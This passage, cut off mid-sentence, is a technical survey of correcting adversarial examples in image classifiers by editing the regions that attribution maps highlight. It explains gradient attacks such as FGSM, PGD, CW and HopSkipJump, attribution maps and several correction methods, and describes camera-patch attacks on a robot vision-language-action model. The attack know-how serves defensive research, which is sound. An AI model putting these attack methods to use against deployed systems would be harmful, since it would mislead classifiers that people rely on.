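# Correcting adversarial examples by editing the regions an explanation points to

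## Adversarial examples, attribution maps and the task of restoring the right label

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier mislabels it after labeling the original correctly. A classifier assigns each input one label from a fixed list. Image classifiers are nearly always neural networks, which compute a score for every label and choose the label with the highest score. Christian Szegedy and colleagues first reported adversarial examples for neural networks in 2013. Most defensive work since then has tried either to make networks harder to fool or to detect altered inputs. A smaller line of work tries to recover, from the altered image, the label that the classifier gave the original.

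One way to restore the right label uses an attribution method, a tool for explaining neural networks that scores how much each part of an input contributed to a given label. The scores laid out over the image form an attribution map. If the map for the wrong label highlights a region, a defender can blur, delete or replace that region and run the classifier again. Supporters of this approach hold that the explanation shows what to repair. Others report restoring the label at least as well without an explanation, and security researchers add that a correction method means little until it has been tested against an attacker who knows about it.

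### What counts as an adversarial example

Write $C(x)$ for the label that the classifier gives to an image $x$, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to get $x' = x + \delta$, and succeeds if

$$C(x) = y, \qquad C(x') \neq y, \qquad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon,$$

where $y$ is the correct label and $\epsilon$ is the largest perturbation allowed. $C(x)$ is the original label and $C(x')$ the false label. Between them runs the decision boundary, the surface in the space of all possible images where the classifier's answer changes from one label to another.

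The subscript $p$ indicates how the size of a change is measured. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the three measures in common use. $L_0$ counts the pixels that changed, however much each one changed. $L_2$ is straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squared changes. $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel, with no limit on how many pixels change. The three can differ widely. Turning one white pixel black gives 1 on all of them, but shifting every pixel of a 224-by-224 grey image by 0.01, which nobody would see, gives an $L_0$ of 50,176, an $L_2$ of 2.24 and an $L_\infty$ of 0.01. Carlini and Wagner concede that none of them perfectly measures what people notice.

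For many uses, it is enough to detect an altered image and reject it, but traffic signs are the usual counterexample. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) imagined a driverless car that misreads a slightly altered stop sign and drives on. Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026) argue in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* that a detector would hardly help. If the car discards the flagged image, it still fails to stop, and if it stops whenever the detector fires, it will halt in moving traffic after somebody tampers with a speed-limit sign. This is a thought experiment, and a real car would also have maps and many camera frames to go on, but it illustrates the kind of task where the defender needs to know what the sign originally was.

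### How attackers make them

Attacks differ in what the attacker can see. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, distinguish a white-box attacker, who has the whole model including its weights, from a black-box attacker, who can only submit inputs and read outputs. Black-box attacks are score-based if the attacker reads the probabilities and decision-based if the attacker reads only the label. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretability is a Kind of Safety*, use "white-box" only for an attacker who also knows the defence, and "grey-box" for one who knows the classifier but is unaware of any defence. An attack designed around the defence is also called an adaptive attack, a term that avoids this ambiguity.

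Attacks also differ in their goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one label chosen in advance. On a dataset with many similar labels, an untargeted attack may only change the label from one breed of sled dog to another, whereas a targeted attack can make the model label a dog as an aeroplane.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the simplest of the common white-box attacks, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

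$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big).$$

$J$ is the loss, a number that rises as the classifier's confidence in the correct label falls. The sign of its gradient $\nabla_x J$ at each pixel shows whether brightening that pixel slightly raises or lowers the loss. FGSM takes a single step, changing every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" argues that this works because small changes add up. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the step shifts the output by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$.

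Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) proposed the basic iterative method (BIM) in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*. BIM repeats FGSM in small steps and, after each one, clips every pixel to within $\epsilon$ of its original value. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does the same from a random starting point inside that range, and many papers treat the two as one method.

Two other white-box attacks look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) treats the decision boundary as flat near the current image, takes the shortest step to it, and repeats until the label changes. It then lengthens the whole perturbation by 2% to cross the boundary. The Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack minimises $\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\,f(x+\delta)$, where the penalty $f$ keeps falling until the false label's raw score exceeds every other label's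 by a margin $\kappa$. With $\kappa = 0$, Carlini and Wagner's usual setting, the result lies just over the boundary, and a larger $\kappa$ moves it further past.

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), from Papernot and colleagues' 2015 paper, makes large changes to a few pixels. It ranks pixels by how much changing them would raise the target label's score and lower the others, alters the highest-ranked ones, and repeats. This ranking is an attribution map that the attacker uses to choose which pixels to change. On handwritten digits, the attack succeeded 97% of the time while altering about 4% of the input.

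The remaining two attacks are black-box. *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* (Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan, 2016) presents LocalSearch, a score-based attack that tries changing single pixels, keeps the few that most reduce the original label's probability, and searches around them in the next round. HopSkipJump, a decision-based attack by Chen and colleagues, starts from an image that already has a wrong label and moves it towards the original by binary search until it reaches the decision boundary. It then uses the labels of random nearby points to estimate which way the boundary faces, takes a step, and returns to the boundary.

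An attack is easier to reverse if it stops just over the decision boundary, because the image then needs only a small change to go back. DeepFool, CW with $\kappa = 0$ and HopSkipJump are designed to stop close to the boundary. JSMA and LocalSearch stop once the label changes, but they take coarse steps and do not trim the result afterwards. FGSM and BIM, as first published, use a fixed perturbation budget. Kurakin and colleagues chose enough steps for BIM to reach the edge of the permitted range, even if the label changed earlier.

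Morimoto and colleagues measured both distances on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, using 1,000 successful untargeted examples per attack. The right-hand column shows the average size of the change that corrected an example when they ran DeepFool on it a second time, which is a fair proxy for the example's distance from the boundary.

| Attack | $L_2$ distance from the original | $L_2$ push that corrected it |
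|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1.139 | 0.0032 |
| BIM | 0.270 | 0.0005 |
| DeepFool | 0.196 | 0.0030 |
| CW | 0.157 | 0.0003 |
| JSMA | 0.724 | 0.0041 |
| LocalSearch | 5.756 | 0.0194 |
| HopSkipJump | 0.468 | 0.0006 |

LocalSearch is the outlier, as expected. FGSM and BIM examples lie closer to the boundary than a fixed budget would suggest, probably because Morimoto and colleagues ran every attack at the default settings of Foolbox, a software library, which presumably searched for the smallest perturbation size that worked. An FGSM example made with one large fixed step could lie much farther past the boundary. An example's distance from its original also doesn't determine its distance from the boundary. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 labels, HopSkipJump's examples lay 23 units from their originals, but a push of about 0.0001 was enough to correct them.

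### How attribution maps work

Let $F_l(x)$ be the classifier's score for label $l$. The simplest map is the plain gradient,

$$g_i = \frac{\partial F_l(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

which measures how fast the score would change if pixel $i$ changed by a tiny amount. It has a known weakness called saturation. Once the score has levelled off, the gradient can be near zero even for a pixel that the label depends on.

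Integrated gradients get round this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline image $b$, usually all black, to the actual image:

$$IG_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F_l\big(b + t(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt.$$

The values add up to $F_l(x) - F_l(b)$, so the map divides the whole difference in score among the pixels.

Grad-CAM works on regions. A convolutional network turns an image into a stack of coarse grids $A^1, A^2, \dots$, each responding to some visual pattern, and Grad-CAM weights each grid by its average gradient:

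$$a_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial F_l}{\partial A^k_{uv}}, \qquad M = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k a_k A^k\Big).$$

$Z$ is the number of cells in a grid. Stretching $M$ to the size of the image produces a smooth patch of high scores, which is convenient for blurring but gives little information about individual pixels.

The fourth kind of map comes from a search. A mask $m$ holds a number from 0 to 1 for each pixel, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 replaces it with the matching pixel of a substitute image $b$, such as a blurred copy. In general form the method solves

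$$\min_{m}\ F_l\big(m \odot x + (1-m)\odot b\big) + \lambda P(m),$$

with $\odot$ for pixel-by-pixel multiplication and $P$ for a penalty that keeps the replaced area small, to which full versions add further terms. The pixels that the mask replaces are the ones on which the label depended.

A classifier with three pixels and two labels shows how far the first two maps can differ. Suppose it computes

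$$f(x) = 4x_1 - 2x_2 + 2x_3 - 1.6$$

and answers "speed limit" if $f$ is positive and "stop" otherwise. The image $(0.1,\ 0.5,\ 0.8)$ scores −0.6, so the classifier correctly answers "stop". FGSM with $\epsilon = 0.1$ turns the image into $(0.2,\ 0.4,\ 0.9)$, which scores +0.2, and the answer becomes "speed limit". These are the maps of the attacked image for the false label, with a black baseline:

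| Pixel | Original | Attacked | Plain gradient | Integrated gradients | Score added by the perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −2 | −0.8 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

In a linear model, the plain gradient is the list of weights, so it is the same before and after the attack, and it ranks pixel 1 first. Integrated gradients multiply each weight by the pixel's brightness and rank pixel 3 first. But pixel 3 was already bright before the attack, and only a quarter of the perturbation's effect on the score came through it, compared with half through pixel 1. The map includes everything in the image that supports "speed limit", and the attacker added only part of that. Subtracting the original image's map would isolate the attacker's contribution exactly, but a defender does not have the original. Blackening either pixel 1 or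 pixel 3 still restores "stop", while blackening pixel 2 raises the score to 1.0, further toward "speed limit".

In real networks, too, high-scoring pixels and altered pixels overlap only partly. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan compared the pixels that LocalSearch altered on ImageNet with a gradient map of the original image. The highest-scoring tenth of the map contained about 23% of the altered pixels, where chance would give 10%.

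### From a flagged image to a restored label

A complete defence of this kind has two parts. A detector $D$ decides whether an input is adversarial, and a corrector $R$ takes the flagged inputs and tries to recover the original label. Wang and colleagues write the pipeline as

$$\text{answer}(x) = \begin{cases} C(x) & \text{if } D(x) = 0,\\ C(R(x)) & \text{if } D(x) = 1.\end{cases}$$

The usual measure of the corrector is the correction rate. Take $N$ images that the classifier got right and that the attack then turned into adversarial examples, and count how many get their original label back:

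$$\text{correction rate} = \frac{\#\{i : C(R(x'_i)) = C(x_i)\}}{N}.$$

The count must exclude failed attacks, because an image that never lost its label would otherwise count as a success. Kurakin and colleagues used an early form of this measure in 2016 and called it the "destruction rate". Their $R$ could be any transformation of the image, including printing it and photographing the print with a phone.

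Papers in this area tend to conflate three outcomes: the defence flags the attack, the false label disappears, or the original label returns. *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Jha, Jha and colleagues, 2019) describes a detector that could easily be mistaken for a corrector. It blacks out a growing share of the pixels, starting with those that have the highest integrated gradients, and checks whether the label changes. With the top 10% of attributions removed, ordinary handwritten digits kept their label, while adversarial ones tended to lose theirs. But the detector counts any change of label as a sign of attack, whatever the new label is, so the paper's figures are evidence about detection and the loss of the false label, not about whether the original label returns.

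Removing an adversarial example's false label is guaranteed to restore the original only when the classifier has just two labels. With ImageNet's 1,000 labels, the example could instead receive any of 998 other wrong ones. Morimoto and colleagues correct an example by re-attack, which means attacking it again to move it away from its false label, and the procedure is meant to continue until the label changes. When the original attack used FGSM to target the classifier's second-ranked label, re-attack restored the original label in more than 91% of cases on all three of their image datasets. When the attack targeted the fifth-ranked label, re-attack restored the original in only 12% to 17% of cases. Reporting only how often the false label disappeared could have made both results look like successes.

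Detection rates should also be reported separately. In one of Morimoto and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the detector caught 77.5% of adversarial examples, averaged over four attacks, and the full pipeline labelled 74.5% correctly. The corrector therefore repaired about 96% of the examples the detector caught, and nearly all the loss came from those it missed. The detector also wrongly flagged 3.6% of the clean images, and the re-attack pushes correctly labelled images among these over the boundary into a wrong label.

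## The case for using the explanation: the map shows what to change

Supporters of explanation-guided correction start from the fact that gradient attacks and gradient-based attribution maps use the same numbers. Wang and colleagues set out the link for a targeted attack. The attacker picks a false label $l$ and repeatedly lowers a loss $J$, which falls as the classifier's confidence in $l$ rises. By the chain rule, each step with step size $\eta$ moves pixel $i$ by

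$$\Delta x_i = -\eta\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i} = -\eta\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial F_l}\cdot\frac{\partial F_l}{\partial x_i} = -\eta\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial F_l}\,g_i .$$

The factor $\partial J/\partial F_l$ is the same for every pixel, so each pixel changes in proportion to $g_i$, its score in the plain-gradient map for the false label. A defender who computes that map should therefore find that the most heavily altered pixels rank highest.

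Wang and colleagues call this description schematic, and it does leave something out. The loss depends on every label's score, not just the false label's. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the full step is

$$\Delta x_i = \eta\Big(g_i^{(l)} - \sum_k p_k\,g_i^{(k)}\Big),$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of label $k$ and $g_i^{(k)}$ is the pixel's gradient for that label. At the start of an attack, nearly all the probability sits on the original label, so the attacker is really following the false label's map minus the original label's map. A pixel that supports both labels equally would score high in the false label's map and hardly move.

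FGSM, BIM and PGD also keep only the gradient's sign, so a high score in the explanation can show where the alteration had more effect, but not which pixels were altered more than their neighbours. In the three-pixel classifier above, with weights 4, −2 and 2, half of the rise in the classifier's score under FGSM came through pixel 1. An attacker who moves pixels in proportion to the gradient gets the same rise from shifts of 0.133, −0.067 and 0.067. Two-thirds of that rise comes through pixel 1, because each pixel's contribution grows with the square of its weight. Removing the top-scoring pixel is a reasonable repair in both cases, but a better one against the proportional attack.

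Wang and colleagues have another reason to look at the maps, which is to detect attacks. When a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a dog, the high scores should lie mostly on the dog. When an attack has produced the wrong label, the high scores may lie elsewhere, and a detector can learn the difference. As part of their reasoning about detection, Wang and colleagues also expect an attacker to keep changing a high-gradient pixel until its gradient is small. This would be a problem for correction, because some of the most altered pixels would then score low in the map the defender computes afterwards, and a corrector that targets high scores would miss them.

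### Searching for the region behind the false label

The first corrector of this kind came out of work on explanation. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, wanted to find the smallest region of an image whose removal makes a label's score collapse. Their method is the mask search described earlier, with two penalties and some random movement:

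$$\min_{m}\ \lambda_1\|1-m\|_1 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_u \|\nabla m(u)\|_\beta^\beta \;+\; \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[F_l(\Phi(x_\tau, m))\big].$$

Here $\Phi(x,m)$ is the image blurred by the mask, $x_\tau$ is the image shifted by a few pixels relative to the mask, and $F_l$ is the probability of the label under study.

The first term adds up how much of the image the mask removes. Without it, the search could blur everything. The second term is a total-variation penalty, which grows when neighbouring mask values differ sharply and so favours smooth blobs over scattered dots. The third is the probability that the search is meant to lower, averaged over random shifts of up to three pixels, which limits the benefit of effects that depend on exact alignment. Fong and Vedaldi also compute the mask on a coarse 28-by-28 grid and enlarge it to the size of the image, which rules out fine detail.

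Most of these constraints stop the search from lowering the score without removing the object. When Fong and Vedaldi ran it with too little constraint, one mask drew structured swirls along the rim of a cup, and another that was meant to delete a pole put sharp artefacts in the sky instead. Both lowered the score but left the object in place, so they were themselves adversarial perturbations. The penalties matter for the explanation view because its supporters want the false label to disappear when the evidence for it does, and these masks removed no evidence.

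Fong and Vedaldi then tried the method on 5,000 adversarial ImageNet images. They made these with a one-step version of Kurakin and colleagues' attack, which changed each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels. They then computed a mask for each image and applied it to that image. The original label, which the network had given before the attack, returned as the top answer 40.64% of the time and was always among the top five. The true label returned 37.32% of the time, so for at least 3% of the images, the recovered original label was wrong. Fong and Vedaldi believed they were the first to recover original labels without changing the network or its training.

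The 40.64% is better evidence than it may look, because the search only lowers the false label's score and its objective doesn't refer to the original label. A random choice among the other 999 labels would pick the original about once in a thousand tries. The top-five result is harder to judge without knowing how often the original label was already in the top five before masking. Other researchers found soon afterwards that it often is. The masks may therefore have moved up a label that was already ranked second, which is still a correction but depends less on the explanation. Kao and colleagues combined optimised masks with Grad-CAM regions in 2022.

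### Sparing the object or repainting it

A defender can also use a map to decide which pixels to leave alone. Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018), in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection*, noticed that common attacks spread their changes over the whole picture, while a classifier responds most strongly where the object is. Disturbing the background should therefore disrupt much of the perturbation while preserving most of the evidence for the right label.

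To spare the object, the defender has to find it, and the only label to hand is false. Prakash and colleagues start from class activation maps, a forerunner of Grad-CAM that locates the regions supporting a given label. They combine the maps for the classifier's five highest-ranked labels, halving the weight at each rank:

$$\hat M = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \frac{M_{c_i}}{2^i}.$$

This works because an attack often reorders the classifier's top labels without replacing them. In 38% of cases, the false label was the classifier's second choice for the clean image. ImageNet has many nearly identical classes, and a map for "African elephant" will usually highlight an Indian elephant too.

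The algorithm then picks a pixel at random and draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number exceeds the pixel's map value, the algorithm replaces the pixel with a random one from a small window nearby. After 100 rounds, a wavelet filter removes the noise these replacements added and some of the attacker's. The filter breaks the image into patterns of different sizes and positions, reduces their strength so that the weak ones disappear, and rebuilds the image.

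Prakash and colleagues tested this on ImageNet photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly. These are the correction rates:

| Version | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random replacement only | 73.5% | 88.0% | 91.4% | 93.1% |
| With the map | 74.6% | 91.2% | 91.1% | 95.2% |
| With the map and the wavelet filter | 76.9% | 92.7% | 94.8% | 98.1% |

The full method also kept the right label on 98.9% of clean images when it took a majority vote over ten runs. These figures are far better than Fong and Vedaldi's, but nearly all of the correction came from random replacement. Using the map added about three points at best, and it lowered the result by a fraction of a point on DeepFool. An attack designed to defeat Pixel Deflection later succeeded.

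Tran, Patrick and colleagues (2020), in *SAD*, use a similar method, applying heavy JPEG compression to the background and light compression to the foreground. However, their map comes from a model that predicts which objects stand out in a picture, not from the classifier. They also measured how well other saliency models performed on the cleaned images, so their results don't measure how often the correct labels return.

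*CIIDefence* (Gupta and Rahtu, 2019) rebuilds only the small areas of an image that most influence the classifier's current answer, whereas earlier defences rebuilt or denoised the entire image. It fills these areas by inpainting, which replaces a region with plausible content, and combines the result with image denoising.

So Pixel Deflection tends to preserve pixels with high scores, while CIIDefence changes them. Both choices are sensible. Prakash and colleagues use the map to find the object, because the classifier needs the object's pixels to recover the right label. Gupta and Rahtu use it to find whatever is producing the current label, which is a natural place to look for the attacker's influence. When the false label is closely related to the original, these can be the same pixels, and the map alone isn't enough to decide whether to keep them.

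### How X-Ensemble detects and corrects

Wang and colleagues built the chain-rule argument into a complete defence called X-Ensemble. It handles an image as follows:

1. It computes four attribution maps for the label that the classifier gave. Two are the plain gradient and integrated gradients. The third, guided backpropagation, computes a gradient but passes back only positive signals, and only through units that were active. The fourth, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts with the label's score and divides it among the units of each earlier layer according to their contributions, until it reaches the pixels.
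2. Five convolutional networks, one for each map and one for the image itself, estimate the probability that the input is clean, that it comes from an $L_2$ attack or that it comes from an $L_\infty$ attack.
3. A random forest, which is a collection of decision trees, combines the five results into a single decision. Wang and colleagues chose a forest partly because it has no gradient for an attacker to follow.
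4. If the forest flags the image, the system selects one map. It considers the map-based networks that agree with the forest and takes the map of the most confident one, measured by the entropy of its three probabilities. It then treats pixel $i$ as suspect if

$$g_i > \alpha\,(g_{\max}-g_{\min}) + g_{\min}.$$

5. Each suspect pixel has a 50% chance of receiving random noise, drawn from a normal distribution whose spread matches that of the image's own pixel values. The other suspects stay as they were.
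6. A copy of the classifier, fine-tuned on images repaired in this way, assigns the final label.

The threshold $\alpha$ was 0.6 for Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothes), 0.9 for CIFAR-10 and 0.5 for ImageNet. It is set relative to the range of scores, so it doesn't fix the number of suspects. The outcome can also depend heavily on which map the system selects. In the three-pixel example, the plain gradient and integrated gradients both make pixels 1 and 3 suspects at $\alpha = 0.5$. At $\alpha = 0.9$, the plain gradient leaves only pixel 1, which accounted for half of the attack's effect, while integrated gradients leave only pixel 3, which accounted for a quarter.

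Wang and colleagues support the corrector with what they call a toy experiment. They took adversarial examples from DeepFool, CW and DDN (another attack that looks for a small $L_2$ perturbation) and set the 5% of pixels with the highest plain-gradient scores to zero. The attacks' success rate fell from 100% to 63.7% for DeepFool, 66.5% for CW and 65.6% for DDN. They count an attack as successful if the classifier gives any wrong label, so roughly a third of the images recovered their original label, not far from Fong and Vedaldi's 41%.

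They conclude that the gradient can pick out the polluted pixels. The experiment doesn't establish this, because it has no control that sets a random 5% of pixels to zero. All three attacks also search for small perturbations, so many kinds of disturbance might push their examples back over the decision boundary. Pixel Deflection, for example, corrected 93% of CW examples on ImageNet by replacing about a hundred pixels at random.

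The full system does much better than the toy. This table gives classification accuracy in per cent, without and with X-Ensemble, against attackers who knew the classifier but not the defence. The ImageNet tests used only 20 of the 1,000 classes.

| Input | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet (20 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 92 → 90 | 86 → 82 | 95 → 89 |
| FGSM | 56 → 84 | 24 → 55 | 44 → 60 |
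| PGD, untargeted | 27 → 79 | 8 → 41 | 2 → 75 |
| PGD, targeted | 66 → 89 | 5 → 62 | 0 → 73 |
| DeepFool | 0 → 87 | 0 → 71 | 1 → 75 |
| CW, untargeted | 0 → 86 | 0 → 74 | 0 → 74 |
| CW, targeted | 0 → 86 | 0 → 74 | 0 → 79 |
| DDN, untargeted | 0 → 90 | 0 → 69 | 3 → 76 |
| DDN, targeted | 0 → 90 | 0 → 71 | 0 → 79 |

Against the three $L_2$ attacks, X-Ensemble raises accuracy from almost zero to between 69% and 90%, but it lowers accuracy on clean images by two to six points. It does worst against untargeted PGD on CIFAR-10, where most images still end up with a wrong label. These errors seem to come from the repair rather than the detector, which separated clean from attacked CIFAR-10 images almost perfectly for all eight attacks (an area under the curve of at least 0.98, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing).

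Wang and colleagues also tested examples that an attacker had made on a different classifier. They balanced this set so that the unprotected classifier got exactly half of it right. X-Ensemble raised accuracy to between 60% and 68% on ImageNet, but lowered it to 43% on CIFAR-10 with FGSM.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from the maps. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the classifier that labels the repaired images on such images, and training on noisy pictures may help by itself. They don't report a version that keeps the fine-tuning but chooses the suspect pixels at random. X-Ensemble did hold up in a white-box test they designed, and it beat unguided smoothing in most comparisons, though sometimes by very little.

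### Repainting with diffusion models

The newer correctors keep Gupta and Rahtu's idea but repaint with a much stronger tool, a diffusion model. This is a network that has learned to turn noise into realistic images by removing the noise in small steps. A defender can add noise to an attacked image and then use the model to clean it. The difficulty is adding enough noise to overwhelm the perturbation without destroying the object.

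In *MSID*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Popovici (2025) limits the damage by repainting only selected regions. The method divides the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, covers each patch in turn and records how the classifier's output changes. It repeats this at several patch sizes, merges the results into one map, and turns the map into a mask of areas for the diffusion model to fill. A last step removes visible artefacts. Popovici reports that accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, was up to 5.42% higher on CIFAR-10 and up to 10.75% higher on ImageNet than with earlier purification methods. The method also kept 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 65% on ImageNet against attacks that alter an image's colours, a known weak point of diffusion-based defences.

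Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Divide and Conquer*, add noise to the whole image but in different amounts. Their map records how strongly the units in each block of the classifier respond at each location. They add heavy noise wherever the response exceeds a threshold in any block, and light noise everywhere else. The diffusion model first repaints the heavily noised areas to fit their surroundings, until the noise is equally light across the image, and then cleans the whole image. The map isn't tied to any particular label, so it is a looser kind of explanation than Grad-CAM or integrated gradients. Pei and colleagues assume that perturbations do the most harm where the network responds strongly.

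Their ImageNet results include the best evidence so far that the location of the repair matters. The first three rows below come from an earlier method by Nie and colleagues, which adds the same noise everywhere. The attacker in these tests knew the defence, used PGD, and averaged over the defence's random noise.

| Noise level | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 everywhere | 74.0% | 40.6% |
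| 0.3 everywhere | 72.9% | 48.2% |
| 0.4 everywhere | 61.7% | 41.7% |
| 0.4 in marked areas, 0.2 elsewhere | 74.5% | 60.1% |

Neither noise level raises accuracy under attack much above 40% when applied to the whole image. Combining them raises it to 60% and keeps accuracy on clean images as high as with light noise alone. Pei and colleagues also changed the denoising procedure, so the map may not account for all of the twelve-point lead over the best uniform setting. But they also varied the threshold, and accuracy under attack fell both when the marked area was too small and when it was too large. On CIFAR-10, the method kept 93% accuracy on clean images and 59% under PGD. Classifiers trained on adversarial examples reached 66% under PGD, but only about 88% on clean images.

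The most recent example applies the idea to robots. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Xu and Li, 2026) studies models that control a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. The attacker places a patch in the camera's view. In simulation, each of seven patches cut the success rate of one model, OpenVLA, to 10% or less on every set of tasks. The patches often work because the model treats them as a second robot.

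The defence uses the map to explain a discrepancy, because there is no false label to explain. Sensors in the joints give the arm's true position, and the model's visual features give its apparent position. If the two are too far apart, the system computes the gradient of the distance between them with respect to each pixel, averaged over several noisy copies of the image. It then hides the highest-ranked parts of the image from the model, a few at a time, until the discrepancy falls below a threshold or it reaches the limit on how much it can hide. Wang, Xu and Li report that this substantially raises task success under attack.

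Their map has the same flaw as integrated gradients in the three-pixel example, which is that it picks out legitimate evidence along with the attack. The patch and the real arm both score high because both affect where the model locates the robot. Hiding the arm would make the model's estimate worse, so the defence uses the joint sensors to work out where the arm must be in the picture and excludes that area from the map. An ordinary image classifier has no second source of information for checking which high-scoring regions belong in the picture.

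## Kao and colleagues' 2022 method: Grad-CAM regions and optimised masks

Kao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Rectifying adversarial inputs using XAI techniques*, treat correction as a separate task. (XAI is short for explainable AI, the field that includes attribution methods.) X-Ensemble combines correction with detection, and Fong and Vedaldi recovered labels as a side use of an explanation tool. Kao and colleagues assume that a reliable detector has already flagged the image, and they try only to recover its original label. This makes the job easier because the corrector never receives clean images, so it can't spoil them.

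Kao and colleagues tested two correctors separately. The Grad-CAM corrector changes pixels in the region that supports the false label. The mask corrector searches for a way to blend the image with a blurred copy of itself so that the false label becomes less probable. The attacker knows everything about the classifier but uses standard attacks that do not take a corrector into account.

### Changing the region behind the false label

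Grad-CAM's weights are average gradients, so saturation affects them too. Sattarzadeh, Sudhakar and colleagues (2021), in *Integrated Grad-CAM*, borrowed the remedy from integrated gradients. They brighten the image gradually from a black baseline $b$ to its real appearance and accumulate the weighted grids along the way:

$$M = \int_0^1 \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k w_k(t)\,\big[A^k(x_t) - A^k(b)\big]\Big)\,dt, \qquad x_t = b + t(x-b).$$

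Here $w_k(t)$ is the gradient of the label's score, summed over the cells of grid $k$, for the partly brightened image $x_t$. In practice, 20 to 50 brightness levels are enough. The improvement over Grad-CAM is small. On photographs of 20 kinds of object, the share of the map that fell on the right object rose from 60.1% to 60.4% for one network, and the time per map rose from 11 to 55 milliseconds.

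Kao and colleagues use Integrated Grad-CAM as follows:

1. They compute the map for the false label at the network's last convolutional layer and enlarge it to the size of the image.
2. They keep the area where the map exceeds a chosen intensity. A lower threshold gives a larger area.
3. They pick a set percentage of the pixels in that area at random, and either delete them or replace them with the matching pixels of a blurred copy.
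4. They classify the result, repeat the process with new random choices, and decide the label from the collected answers.

Kao and colleagues chose the last layer because Grad-CAM's maps get worse at earlier ones, but the last layer's grid is coarse. In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, that grid has only 7 by 7 cells for a 224 by 224 pixel image, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. At best, such a map shows which part of the picture supports the false label.

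The corrector therefore depends on the network using different parts of the picture for the two labels. Kao and colleagues report that the false label's region in the attacked image usually doesn't overlap with the original label's region in the clean one. Two other papers offer some support. Chakraborty, Trehan and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing Adversarial Explanations with Grad-CAM*, attacked five networks with FGSM and saw the highlighted region shift consistently in all of them. *Grad-CAM* (2016), which introduced the method, gives the example of a photograph of a dog and a cat. After an attack, the network gave "airliner" a probability above 99.99% and both animals probabilities near zero, yet the maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still highlighted the right animals, so the picture still contained evidence for the original labels. This support is limited because a shifted region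 can still overlap with the old one, and an airliner resembles a dog less than most other labels would.

### Searching for a mask with iGOS

The mask corrector adapts Integrated-Gradients Optimized Saliency (iGOS), a method for explaining classifiers from Qi, Khorram and Li's *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients* (2019). Its objective is close to Fong and Vedaldi's, with the same size penalty, weighted by $\lambda_1$, and smoothness penalty on the mask $m$. The substitute image $b$ is a blurred copy of the image $x$.

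What Qi and colleagues changed is the search. An ordinary gradient describes only tiny changes to the mask. Following it took Fong and Vedaldi 300 steps per image, and such a search can get stuck in a poor solution. But the label's lowest score is roughly known in advance, because the score is close to its minimum when $m$ is zero everywhere and the image is all blur. Qi and colleagues therefore average the gradient over $S$ masks, usually 20, spaced evenly between zero and the current mask:

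$$d = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{\partial}{\partial m}F_l\Big(\tfrac{s}{S}m\odot x + \big(1-\tfrac{s}{S}m\big)\odot b\Big).$$

This direction reflects how the score changes all the way to full blur. iGOS adds the ordinary gradients of the two penalties, tries a large step, and shrinks the step until the objective falls enough. It then clips the mask to between 0 and 1. Ten to twenty steps are usually enough. At full resolution, iGOS took about 6 seconds per image on one graphics card, compared with 17 for the older search.

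Qi and colleagues judge a mask by two tests. The deletion test removes pixels in order of importance and records the label's probability as they go, so a low average is good. The insertion test starts from the blurred image and restores the most important pixels first, so a high average is good. A mask that lowers the probability by confusing the network, without removing the evidence, can do well at deletion but tends to do badly at insertion. This happened when Qi and colleagues dropped the smoothness penalty at full resolution. The deletion score improved slightly, from 0.034 to 0.031, but the insertion score fell from 0.525 to 0.371.

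Kao and colleagues drop that penalty and the size penalty as well. They found that the two made the region too smooth and too small, and they wanted to select essential pixels, not an area. For an adversarial image $x'$ with false label $l$, this leaves

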